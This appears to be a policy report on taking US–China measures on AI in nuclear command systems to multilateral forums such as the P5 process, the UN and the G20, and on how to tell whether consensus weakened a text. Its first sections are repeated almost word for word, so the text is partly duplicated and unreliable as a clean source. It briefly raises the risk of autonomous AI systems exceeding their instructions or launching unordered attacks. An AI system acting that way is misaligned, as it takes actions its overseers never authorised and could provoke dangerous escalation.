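# Pursuing US–China AI risk measures through the P5 process, the United Nations and the G20

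## The measures, the forums and how to judge whether a text was weakened

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence and hold two of its three largest nuclear arsenals, but they have agreed on very little about the risks of AI. Their main agreement is a sentence from November 2024 in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump added a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, though there is little detail on either so far.

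The two governments also meet in multilateral forums. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five hold informal talks on nuclear matters, known as the P5 process, and join the treaty's other members at a Review Conference, normally every five years. China and the United States also have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, votes in the UN General Assembly, and places in the G20 group of large economies and in APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies.

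A measure that stalls between Washington and Beijing might advance in one of these forums. A pledge that five or 190 states make together looks less like a concession to a rival, and it can bring in Russia, which any serious nuclear measure must eventually include. Some of the forums also have agendas, chairs and reporting habits that a new bilateral dialogue would have to build. But each extra participant can also object. Where everyone has to agree, the drafters must satisfy the least willing state, and the easiest way to do that is to cut the provisions it opposes. The United States and China might therefore agree to less in a wider forum than they would have alone.

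Two claims remain to be tested. The first is that China is more willing to commit itself in multilateral settings, and the second is that wider forums weaken the texts they adopt. American willingness to make commitments is also in doubt. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

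### Nuclear command systems and the human in the loop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack and carry orders about nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes a president's authority over nuclear operations from the means of exercising it, two things the term tends to blur. In US doctrine, the president exercises this authority through five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. The means are facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and staff. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them.

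AI could enter at several points along the chain. Early-warning models could help to tell a missile launch from a harmless flash in satellite or radar data. Data-fusion software could merge the reports of many sensors into one picture. Decision-support tools could rank options or predict how an adversary will respond. Communications software could reroute messages around damaged links or detect an intruder on the network. These uses all shape what a leader believes when deciding whether to launch, though none gives a machine the power to launch anything. The leader has only minutes to decide in some scenarios, such as firing on warning before the incoming missiles land.

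Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought indirect entry "all but certain". An image-recognition model in a conventional intelligence unit, or a language model that an analyst uses to frame a problem, can influence an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners, who may never learn that AI was involved. People under stress also tend to trust machine output too much (automation bias), so several people could pass on a small early error without challenging it. Shanahan sees benefits, including steadier tracking and better warning, but judges that they probably do not outweigh the danger of much faster decisions or of less human involvement in them.

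The usual shorthand for human involvement is the "loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from a 2012 US Defense Department policy, which says a human is in the loop when the system requires an operator to select a target and authorise the attack. A human on the loop can stop the system, which otherwise proceeds. With the human out of the loop, the system runs by itself. For example, a warning system that detects a launch and prepares a response would wait for an order with a human in the loop, go ahead unless an officer halted it with a human on the loop, and go ahead with no chance for an officer to halt it with the human out of the loop.

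These terms were developed for individual weapons and fit a whole command system badly. A president who personally gives the order is in the loop by any definition, even if all the information behind it came from a model that nobody present can check. It therefore matters a great deal which steps a commitment to human control covers. Some versions cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others cover every action that informs the decision or carries it out, including warning, fusion and decision support. According to the Arms Control Association, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states have affirmed the principle of human control in some form. However, its July 2026 review found no agreed definitions or guidelines, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

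### Four measures that could move to a wider forum

The most concrete bilateral proposals come from a Track 2 dialogue, a series of meetings between non-government experts meant to inform officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run it with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy since October 2019. 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a report from the Tsinghua centre, count fourteen rounds and three glossaries of AI terms from each side. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published recommendations shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarised both papers.

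**Human control of nuclear use.** Jiang wants an explicit red line that stops AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. This measure builds on the Biden–Xi sentence. It is the least demanding of the four, which is also its weakness, because it asks governments only to repeat a policy they already claim to have. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described the principle as an important point of convergence between the two countries, while both showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems.

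**A ban on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems** would, in its full form, rule out any use of AI to attack the other side's nuclear warning and communications. Sisson and Jiang both propose narrower rules. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and he adds protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Under either rule, as Reuters describes them, a general could still order an AI-assisted attack. Sisson and Jiang are concerned with attacks that nobody ordered. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a third party's control, and the country attacked might have only minutes to work out whether its rival meant it.

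**A shared definition of human control.** Jiang asks the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. His request comes after fourteen rounds of dialogue and six glossaries, which suggests that agreement is difficult. It could be harder in a wider forum. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it opposed the use of "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases in international agreements, because they have no clear definition in international law. The Arms Control Association, which reports this, also notes that Russia accepts human control over AI-enabled weapons as an important constraint, so the disagreement is partly over vocabulary, which is what this measure is meant to settle.

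Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries about a chain of automatic reactions in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, the other side reads the response as an attack, and retaliation begins before anyone understands the first event. A call could establish that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. One objection is that a hotline already exists and has failed. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. This objection seems to us strong for a military crisis but weaker for a technical warning sent before one.

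## The measures, the forums and how to judge whether a text was weakened

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence and hold two of the three largest nuclear arsenals, but their governments have agreed on very little about the risks of AI. Their main agreement is a sentence from November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump added a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, but neither has much detail so far.

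The two governments also meet in multilateral forums. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five hold informal talks on nuclear matters, known as the P5 process, and meet the treaty's other members at a Review Conference, normally every five years. China and the United States also have permanent seats on the UN Security Council and votes in the UN General Assembly, and both belong to the G20 group of large economies and to APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies.

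A measure that stalls between Washington and Beijing might advance in one of these forums, though perhaps only in a weaker form. A pledge that five or 190 states make together looks less like a concession to a rival. It can also bring in Russia, which any serious nuclear measure must eventually include. And some of the forums already have agendas, chairs and reporting practices that a new bilateral dialogue would have to create. But each additional participant can also object. Where everyone has to agree, the drafters must satisfy the least willing state, and the easiest way to do that is to cut provisions.

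That leaves two claims to test: that China is more willing to commit itself in multilateral settings, and that wider forums weaken what they adopt. American willingness is in doubt too. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Nuclear command systems and the human in the loop

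Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack and carry orders about nuclear weapons. People often confuse a president's authority over nuclear operations with the means of exercising it, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) separates the two. In US doctrine, the president exercises this authority through five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision exists. The means are facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and staff. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for exercising this authority, and many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them.

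AI could be used at several points along the chain. An early-warning model could help to tell a missile launch from a harmless flash in satellite data. Data-fusion software could merge the reports of many sensors into one picture. Decision-support tools could rank options or predict how an adversary will respond. In communications, AI could reroute messages around damaged links or detect an intruder on the network. All of these uses can affect what a leader believes when deciding whether to launch, even though none gives a machine the power to launch anything. In some scenarios, such as firing on warning before the incoming missiles land, the leader has only minutes to decide.

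Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter them indirectly. An image-recognition model in a conventional intelligence unit, or a language model that an analyst uses to frame a problem, can influence an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners, who may never learn that AI was involved. People under stress also tend to trust machine output too much (automation bias), so a small error could pass through several people without challenge. Shanahan expects some benefits, including steadier tracking and better warning, but thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

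People usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from a 2012 US Defense Department policy, under which a human is in the loop when the system requires an operator to select a target and authorise the attack. A human on the loop can stop the system, which otherwise proceeds without authorisation. With the human out of the loop, the system runs by itself. Suppose a warning system detects a launch and prepares a response. With a human in the loop, it waits for an order. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless an officer halts it. With the human out of the loop, it goes ahead and no officer can halt it.

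These terms suit individual weapons better than a whole command system. A president who gives the order personally is in the loop by any definition, even if every fact on the screen came from a model that nobody in the room can check. The effect of a human control commitment therefore depends heavily on how much of the process leading to the order it covers. Some versions cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others cover every action that informs the decision or carries it out, which would include warning, fusion and decision support. According to the Arms Control Association, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states have affirmed the principle of human control in some form. However, its July 2026 review found no agreed definitions or guidelines and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

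### Four measures that could move to a wider forum

Some of the most concrete bilateral proposals come from a Track 2 dialogue, a series of meetings between non-government experts meant to inform officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run it with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy since October 2019. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Tsinghua centre, records fourteen rounds and three glossaries of AI terms from each side. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published papers with recommendations. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarises both.

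Human control of nuclear use is the most familiar measure. Jiang wants an explicit red line that stops AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. This builds on the Biden–Xi sentence and is easy to agree to, since governments would be repeating a policy they already claim to have. That is also a weakness, because they can agree to it without changing what they do. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described the principle as an important point of convergence between the two countries, even while both showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems.

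A full ban on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems would go further, ruling out any use of AI to attack the other side's nuclear warning and communications. Sisson and Jiang both propose narrower rules. Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and he adds protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Under either rule, as Reuters describes them, a general could apparently still order an AI-assisted attack. Sisson worries about attacks that nobody ordered, because an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The target country might then struggle to work out whether its rival intended the attack.

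Jiang also asks the two governments for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. One is still needed after fourteen rounds of dialogue and six glossaries. A wider forum could make agreement harder. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it opposed using "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases in international agreements, because they have no clear definition in international law. The Arms Control Association, which reports this, also notes that Russia accepts human control over AI-enabled weapons as an important constraint. The dispute is therefore partly over wording, but agreed wording is what this measure is meant to produce.

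The remaining candidate is a channel for communicating about incidents. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline because he fears a chain of automatic reactions in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, the other side reads the response as an attack, and retaliation begins before anyone understands the first event. A call could establish that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two militaries already have a crisis hotline, but its record is poor. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Her objection is strong for a military crisis that unfolds in minutes, but probably weaker for a technical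 warning about a misbehaving model.

Some of these measures are easier to take to a wider forum than others. Any number of states can sign a declaration about human control, but a channel needs named staff at each end and a willingness to share sensitive information, and both get harder to secure as more states join. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), the chair's summary of a Track 2 meeting on civil nuclear power, names the P5 process as one possible route for cooperation on AI and nuclear matters. But it also records the view that US–China cooperation is most likely on technical issues and incident prevention, the areas that benefit least from including more states.

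### Where the official talks stand

Neither government has publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals, and official talks have been intermittent. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), the last official AI dialogue under Biden was in May 2024, and the decision to start a new one came during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chinese and US teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The White House announced the outcome on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington.

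*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' separate texts. In the American text, the countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. In the Chinese text, from the following day, the dialogue is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the same purpose and the next exchange "in November 2026". In both texts, the countries agree to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

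Nearly all the details the channel needs in order to work are still undecided. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it had no start date and that nobody had defined which incidents or what information it would cover. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and that the two then need a common threshold for telling each other. Sisson said in the same report that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

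The American side has described a fuller agenda than the Chinese. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and wanted to discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes found neither item in China's public summary. Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

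Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported that China's foreign ministry declined on 8 October to give a date for the November exchange. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November. That date comes from a single report, and whether the delegations met remains unconfirmed as of early December 2026.

UDN also names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who runs trade talks with Washington, as the leads. The choice of leads may matter for the nuclear measures. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while Washington spreads the subject over several agencies. The new dialogue runs through economic officials instead, and the topics Bessent listed in public do not include nuclear command systems. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited September results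 may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the case for trying other forums is stronger.

### Six forums and their rules

The forums differ most in who can stop a text. Under the consensus rule, any participant can block a text by objecting. In a recorded vote, the majority decides, and the record lists how each state voted.

| Forum | Members | Nuclear-armed states among them | How it decides | Legal force |
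|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | All five | Consensus, with a rotating chair | None; joint statements are political |
| Review Conference | About 190 NPT members | The five; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Consensus in practice, although the rules permit a vote | Political; an outcome document does not amend the treaty |
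| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | All nine | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions; some texts pass without a vote | Recommendation only |
| Security Council | Five permanent and ten elected members | The five, plus any that win an elected seat | Nine votes of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member | Its decisions bind all UN members |
| G20 | Nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union | The five and India | Consensus | Political |
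| APEC | Twenty-one economies | China, Russia and the United States | Consensus | Political and voluntary |

No forum in the table can bind China or the United States against its will. The Security Council can create legal duties, but either government can veto them. The General Assembly can only make recommendations, though it can do so over their objections. The other four can act only if China, the United States and Russia all agree. The Assembly is the only one of the six where all nine nuclear-armed states have a seat by right. The military AI summits, which several governments have hosted since 2023, work differently because the organisers prepare a text and each government chooses whether to endorse it.

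### Judging whether a text lost strength

Dilution is the weakening of a commitment as states negotiate it. Diplomats rarely admit to it, and a final text can sound much like the draft. Five questions help to detect it: whom the text binds, what it controls, how strong its verb is, what follow-up it sets, and which nuclear-armed states accept it.

Two invented sentences show how the questions work. Suppose that three of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states bring this draft to a Review Conference:

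> The nuclear-weapon states will keep a human in control of every step that informs or carries out a decision to use nuclear weapons, and will report to the next Review Conference on how they do so.

After four weeks the conference adopts this, with no objection from any of the five:

> The Conference encourages all states that possess nuclear weapons to consider the importance of human control over decisions to use them.

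On the first question, the text has grown on paper. The draft bound five states and the final version addresses all nine, but four of those are outside the treaty and have made no commitment. On the second, the text is much narrower. The draft covered the whole chain from warning to launch order, while the final sentence covers only the decision at the end, so a state could hand early warning to a model and still comply. The wording has also weakened from "will keep" to "encourages … to consider", which a government can satisfy without adopting the measure. The final text drops the report to the next conference. On the last question, the text has improved, with five nuclear-armed supporters compared with three for the draft.

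Combining the answers into one score would hide the trade-off between what a text requires and which states support it. A text that loses scope but gains the support of China and Russia may be worth having, or everyone may accept it because it requires nothing. The reverse also happens. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt the first sentence word for word over the objections of every state it addresses. That text would then pass the second, third and fourth questions and fail the fifth.

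Whether a text counts as weakened also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with its first draft shows what was lost in negotiation, which bears on the claim that wider forums weaken texts. The claim about China calls for a *different* comparison, with what China and the United States have already said to each other, to see whether the forum moved them at all. A forum can dilute a draft and still advance the measure, because a text that loses half its content may still go further than anything the two countries have agreed alone. A Chinese vote in favour is weak evidence on the claim about China if the text calls for less from China than it had already said to Washington.

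## The P5 process and the attempts to put AI on its agenda

The P5 process is the smallest of the six forums, and its members hold the vast majority of the world's nuclear weapons. They have spent years defining terms and explaining their nuclear doctrines to one another, work that most AI measures would also need. There is no public sign that the five governments have ever taken up AI as a separate agenda item, although non-government experts have been urging them to since 2024.

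### How the process began and how it works

Accounts of when the process began differ, mostly because they count from different events. Des Browne, then the British defence secretary, proposed it on 5 February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, where he offered to host a technical conference for the five states' nuclear laboratories to work on ways to verify disarmament. The first conference took place in London on 3–4 September 2009. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a history based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, recounts that by then the agenda had widened and most participants were policy officials. *The Potential of the P5 Process* (Countryman, 2025) dates the process from 2010, when the five decided to turn the single conference into a series. Some accounts give 2007, which is probably a mistake. In their joint statement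 after the London conference, the five traced the idea to Browne's February 2008 speech (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament*, 2026).

One state at a time chairs the process, usually for about a year. The chair organises the meetings and coordinates work between them. Hoell and Persbo list the hosts up to 2020, and the James Martin Center reprints several announcements by the chairs since then.

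| Date | Chair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | United Kingdom | First conference, in London |
| June–July 2011 | France | The five set up a working group on a glossary of nuclear terms |
| June 2012 | United States | They agree a work plan for the glossary, with China leading |
| April 2013 | Russia | They confirm 2015 as the glossary's deadline |
| 2014 | China | Annual conference |
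| 2015 | United Kingdom | London conference; the first glossary goes to the Review Conference |
| 2016 | United States | Washington conference, the last for more than two years |
| January 2019 | China | Beijing conference agrees the first formal work plan, with five items |
| February 2020 | United Kingdom | London conference announces a second glossary and makes doctrine talks permanent |
| December 2021 | France | Last meeting of senior officials |
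| February and July 2024 | Russia | Working-level meetings in Riyadh and Geneva |
| December 2024 | China | Expert-level meeting on doctrines, in Dubai |
| From September 2025 | United Kingdom | Two meetings by the time of the 2026 Review Conference |
| October 2026 | France | Unpublicised meeting in New York |

The rotation depends on each state's willingness to take its turn. France did not host the conference that the five had announced for 2017, and Russia, next in the earlier order, did not host one in 2018. China restarted the formal conferences after taking the chair in July 2018.

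Officials from the five resist writing down any procedure. One told Hoell and Persbo that the process has to stay "organic" so it can adjust quickly. In practice, an item seems to reach the agenda when one state proposes it, the other four accept it and somebody offers to run it. The glossary went through all three steps. The five discussed sharing definitions in 2009, created a working group in 2011 and approved a Chinese-led work plan in 2012. Britain later took on the doctrine talks, and France the technical talks about a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. AI would also need a sponsor.

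The five states must agree on procedure as well as on the final text. Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes that long disagreements over timing, venue, agenda and the rank of participants have given governments an excuse to avoid more intensive talks. Meetings can also be delayed when no state objects. In 2019 Britain planned a doctrine meeting for November, then moved it to January because one member's experts were unavailable, and the meeting had still not taken place by the following July. Once officials agree on a text, their capitals must also approve it. Officials finished the new glossary in February 2020 but still had to send it back for this approval.

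### What the five have managed to agree

The glossary is the closest precedent for an agreed definition of human control. The first edition appeared at the 2015 Review Conference, six years after the London conference and four years after the working group was created. Some of the non-nuclear states there were disappointed that it borrowed a number of definitions from older US–Soviet and international glossaries and left out vocabulary about disarmament. An official from one of the five states rejected this criticism, saying that a state that adopts an existing definition reaffirms the work behind it. This is a fair reply where older agreed definitions exist, but there are very few for AI in nuclear command systems.

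Work on the glossary's second edition began in 2019 and went faster, with four meetings in twelve months, three of them in Beijing. China wanted a long document to show progress. Officials from other states doubted that the group could do in months what they had expected in 2015 to take several years. Hoell and Persbo saw a trade-off between a long glossary of familiar definitions and a shorter one that settled real disagreements. A definition of "human control" would belong in the shorter glossary.

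The doctrine exchanges have produced no joint text. At the October 2019 session in New York, the five states circulated their doctrines in advance, gave short national statements and asked each other questions. Officials from all five told Hoell and Persbo that these talks had "immense value" in clearing up misunderstandings, but when observers in London asked for an example, the delegations declined to give one. Sahil Shah's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (European Leadership Network, 2026) describes the exchanges as largely static, with formal presentations that do little to test how one state interprets another's posture.

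The best-known product of the P5 process is the joint statement of 3 January 2022, which senior officials had negotiated the month before. Its central sentence, quoted in MIA's *Five permanent Security Council members issue statement on nukes*, affirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the sentence famous in the 1980s. According to Countryman, each of the five states insisted on adding text, which diluted its simplicity.

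Consensus usually dilutes a text by narrowing and softening it, but here the central sentence survived word for word, and Britain, China and France endorsed a formula that had belonged to Washington and Moscow. The dilution came from the extra text around that sentence and the lack of any procedure for acting on it. A five-power sentence on human control might well keep its core too, but with a reminder of each state's own doctrine attached. The 2022 statement also did little to protect the P5 process from the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine the following month.

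### Lower-level meetings since 2022

After the invasion, contact among senior officials of the five nearly stopped. Countryman reports that for the next three years officials two bureaucratic levels lower met less often and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. These were the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Some participants told him that discussion at this level was often more substantive than among their superiors. He doesn't say why, but one possible reason is that the junior officials no longer had a joint statement to negotiate. He argues elsewhere in the article that drafting such statements takes time away from explaining positions.

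Shah writes that risk-reduction talks have mostly not gone beyond identifying what drives risk, partly because the lower-ranking delegations have no political mandate to do more. Russia and, to a lesser extent, China have resisted agreeing to new measures, although both had recently become more willing to discuss specific tools.

Britain was due to keep the chair through the 2026 Review Conference, and France now holds it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, alongside the General Assembly's First Committee. Its sources were diplomats who asked for anonymity, and none of the five governments has publicly described the meeting's content or outcome. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the American, Chinese and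 Russian leaders repeated the 2022 sentence in Shenzhen the next month, without Britain or France.

### Whether the five governments have discussed AI

The public record points to no formal discussion of AI in the P5 process. In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* stated that the official process did not cover the link between AI and nuclear weapons. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, was well placed to know because it wrote the paper with the organisers of an expert dialogue, who had consulted diplomats from all five states.

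Later evidence also suggests that AI is not an established subject of P5 talks. Britain told the 2026 Review Conference in its report that the exchanges it chaired covered doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce it. In April 2026, Shah wrote of "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states. The same month, the French foreign minister said the five should discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on fissile material, the test-ban treaty and strategic stability in 2026. France also told the conference that the dialogue is dedicated to doctrines and risk reduction.

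These headings are broad, and a delegation could easily have raised AI under any of them in a closed meeting. But the five do not seem to have agreed on an AI item with a lead state and a task. They have not made a joint commitment to human control either, though each has made one alone or in a smaller group, as the three Western nuclear powers did in a 2022 working paper.

Several reasons may explain the reluctance. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five states' views, found wide acknowledgement of the risks, but also a desire for a strategic edge and a fear of falling behind competitors. The Future of Life Institute adds that the governments are unsure how they might use AI in nuclear command, which would make it hard for any delegation to state a position. It also suggests that a government could deny the risks to keep public support while spending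 heavily on the technology.

### The Normandy roundtables

Most of the detailed work on AI for these five states has come from the Normandy P5 Initiative, a Track 2 dialogue that is separate from the P5 process despite its name. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, convene experts from the five countries, with funding from the Future of Life Institute and others. The conveners have some access to officials. In June and August 2022 they met the disarmament ambassadors of China, France, Russia and Britain and the acting US representative, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022).

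The initiative began with catastrophic risks in general. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) summarizes the December 2023 roundtable in Geneva, where one session dealt with AI and nuclear command systems. The conveners found that session useful enough to devote the next year to the subject.

The experts met online on 24 June 2024. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's summary, *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), they thought any agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems would be difficult in the current climate. They named the P5 process as the obvious place to discuss the subject and thought a joint declaration on human responsibility for nuclear decisions should be achievable. The declaration would require strong direction from the five leaders, they said, and delegates able to hold a substantive exchange. The talks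 could then cover what assurances the five states might give each other about their use of AI, and what each feared from the others' use. This might lead to a shared understanding of which systems were too dangerous to use.

Many of the experts said that AI could not be discussed apart from cyber and space security, yet the summary also says that a declaration was achievable if governments kept AI separate. Nobody resolved this tension. The second view seems more practical to us for a short declaration, since adding cyber and space would bring in two more sets of disputes. The first view may be right for anything more ambitious, such as a ban on attacking nuclear command systems, which is already partly about cyber operations.

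The last roundtable took place in Geneva in early December 2024. Some sources date it to February 2025, when the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025). The official P5 process met in Dubai on 4 December, the day the Geneva roundtable opened. China's announcement of the Dubai meeting mentions doctrines but not AI.

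The experts proposed that the five extend their glossary to AI in nuclear command systems, partly because terminology would be a good way to get a dialogue started. They wanted a recently created experts' track within the official process to take up the subject. Other suggestions included:

- a crisis channel for doubts about AI systems or malfunctions in them
- joint guidelines against systems that could start a pre-emptive strike automatically on the basis of a prediction
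- regular national audits and fail-safe reviews, which look for ways a command system could go wrong
- published nuclear doctrines that explain the role of AI.

The conveners said that their summary was not a consensus document, and the experts seem to have disagreed on a basic point. In the Geneva Centre's version, neural networks, the technology behind computer vision and large language models, should not be used in military systems at all. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) covers the same meeting but calls only for a second source of information where probabilistic AI helps to detect threats. No major military is likely to accept a complete ban on neural networks, but the five governments could discuss requiring a second source.

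In their February 2025 paper, the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group developed this material into a fuller framework. The five states would pledge not to use AI to access or disrupt each other's nuclear command systems, and not to feed those systems false data. They would also keep the launch command physically separate from decision support and early warning. A new intergovernmental agency would recommend standards, though it might begin by offering only training. The two organizations concede that "it may be utopian to demand any form of transparency" about algorithms, and that verification would be harder than for missiles, which are visible.

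The paper describes two ways to reach a declaration. In the bottom-up approach, officials add AI to the existing dialogue and work towards a text. In the top-down approach, the leaders issue a short statement on human primacy and then tell their governments to prepare the details. The top-down approach looks more likely to succeed, because Biden and Xi produced their sentence as leaders, and the officials who now attend P5 meetings lack the authority to promise much. But the five leaders have never met through the P5 process, so someone would have to negotiate such a statement outside it.

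Individual experts have asked for less. In March 2025, Countryman suggested that all five states adopt the US–China principle and put it into practice. He had shared many of his ideas with Chinese officials at the start of China's 2024–25 term. Shah wants the five to include technologists in their delegations and perhaps set up a working group on AI. He also sees a clear need for them to develop shared frameworks for understanding how AI changes crises, and common minimum standards, including for human control. The working group is probably the easiest part of his proposal for a cautious government to accept, because setting one up requires no agreement on policy.

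### What a glossary entry for "human control" would involve

The glossary proposal sounds modest. It becomes harder once someone has to write the entry. The wording has to be tight enough to answer Jiang's worry about identical words with different meanings. China has led the glossary work since 2012, so a Chinese official would probably prepare the first draft. Suppose it read like this:

> **Human control** is the ability of authorised people to make every decision to use nuclear weapons, including the ability to assess any AI output that informs the decision.

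The second half of this invented entry follows the Strategic Foresight Group in defining human control broadly, so that it includes assessing information from AI systems. Officials and technical experts from all five states would have to accept the wording before each government approved it. No government has stated a position on such an entry, so the objections below are our guesses, based on what is known about each state.

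Russia would probably cause the most difficulty. Its objection to "meaningful human control" could extend to the shorter phrase. It also has a practical reason to be careful about the words "every decision". The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss Perimeter as background to today's debate, and the programme's outline says that Russia needs an automated chain of command while the United States does not. Russia could ask whether an order prepared in advance counts as human control, and it might prefer leaving the entry out to answering that question about its own forces.

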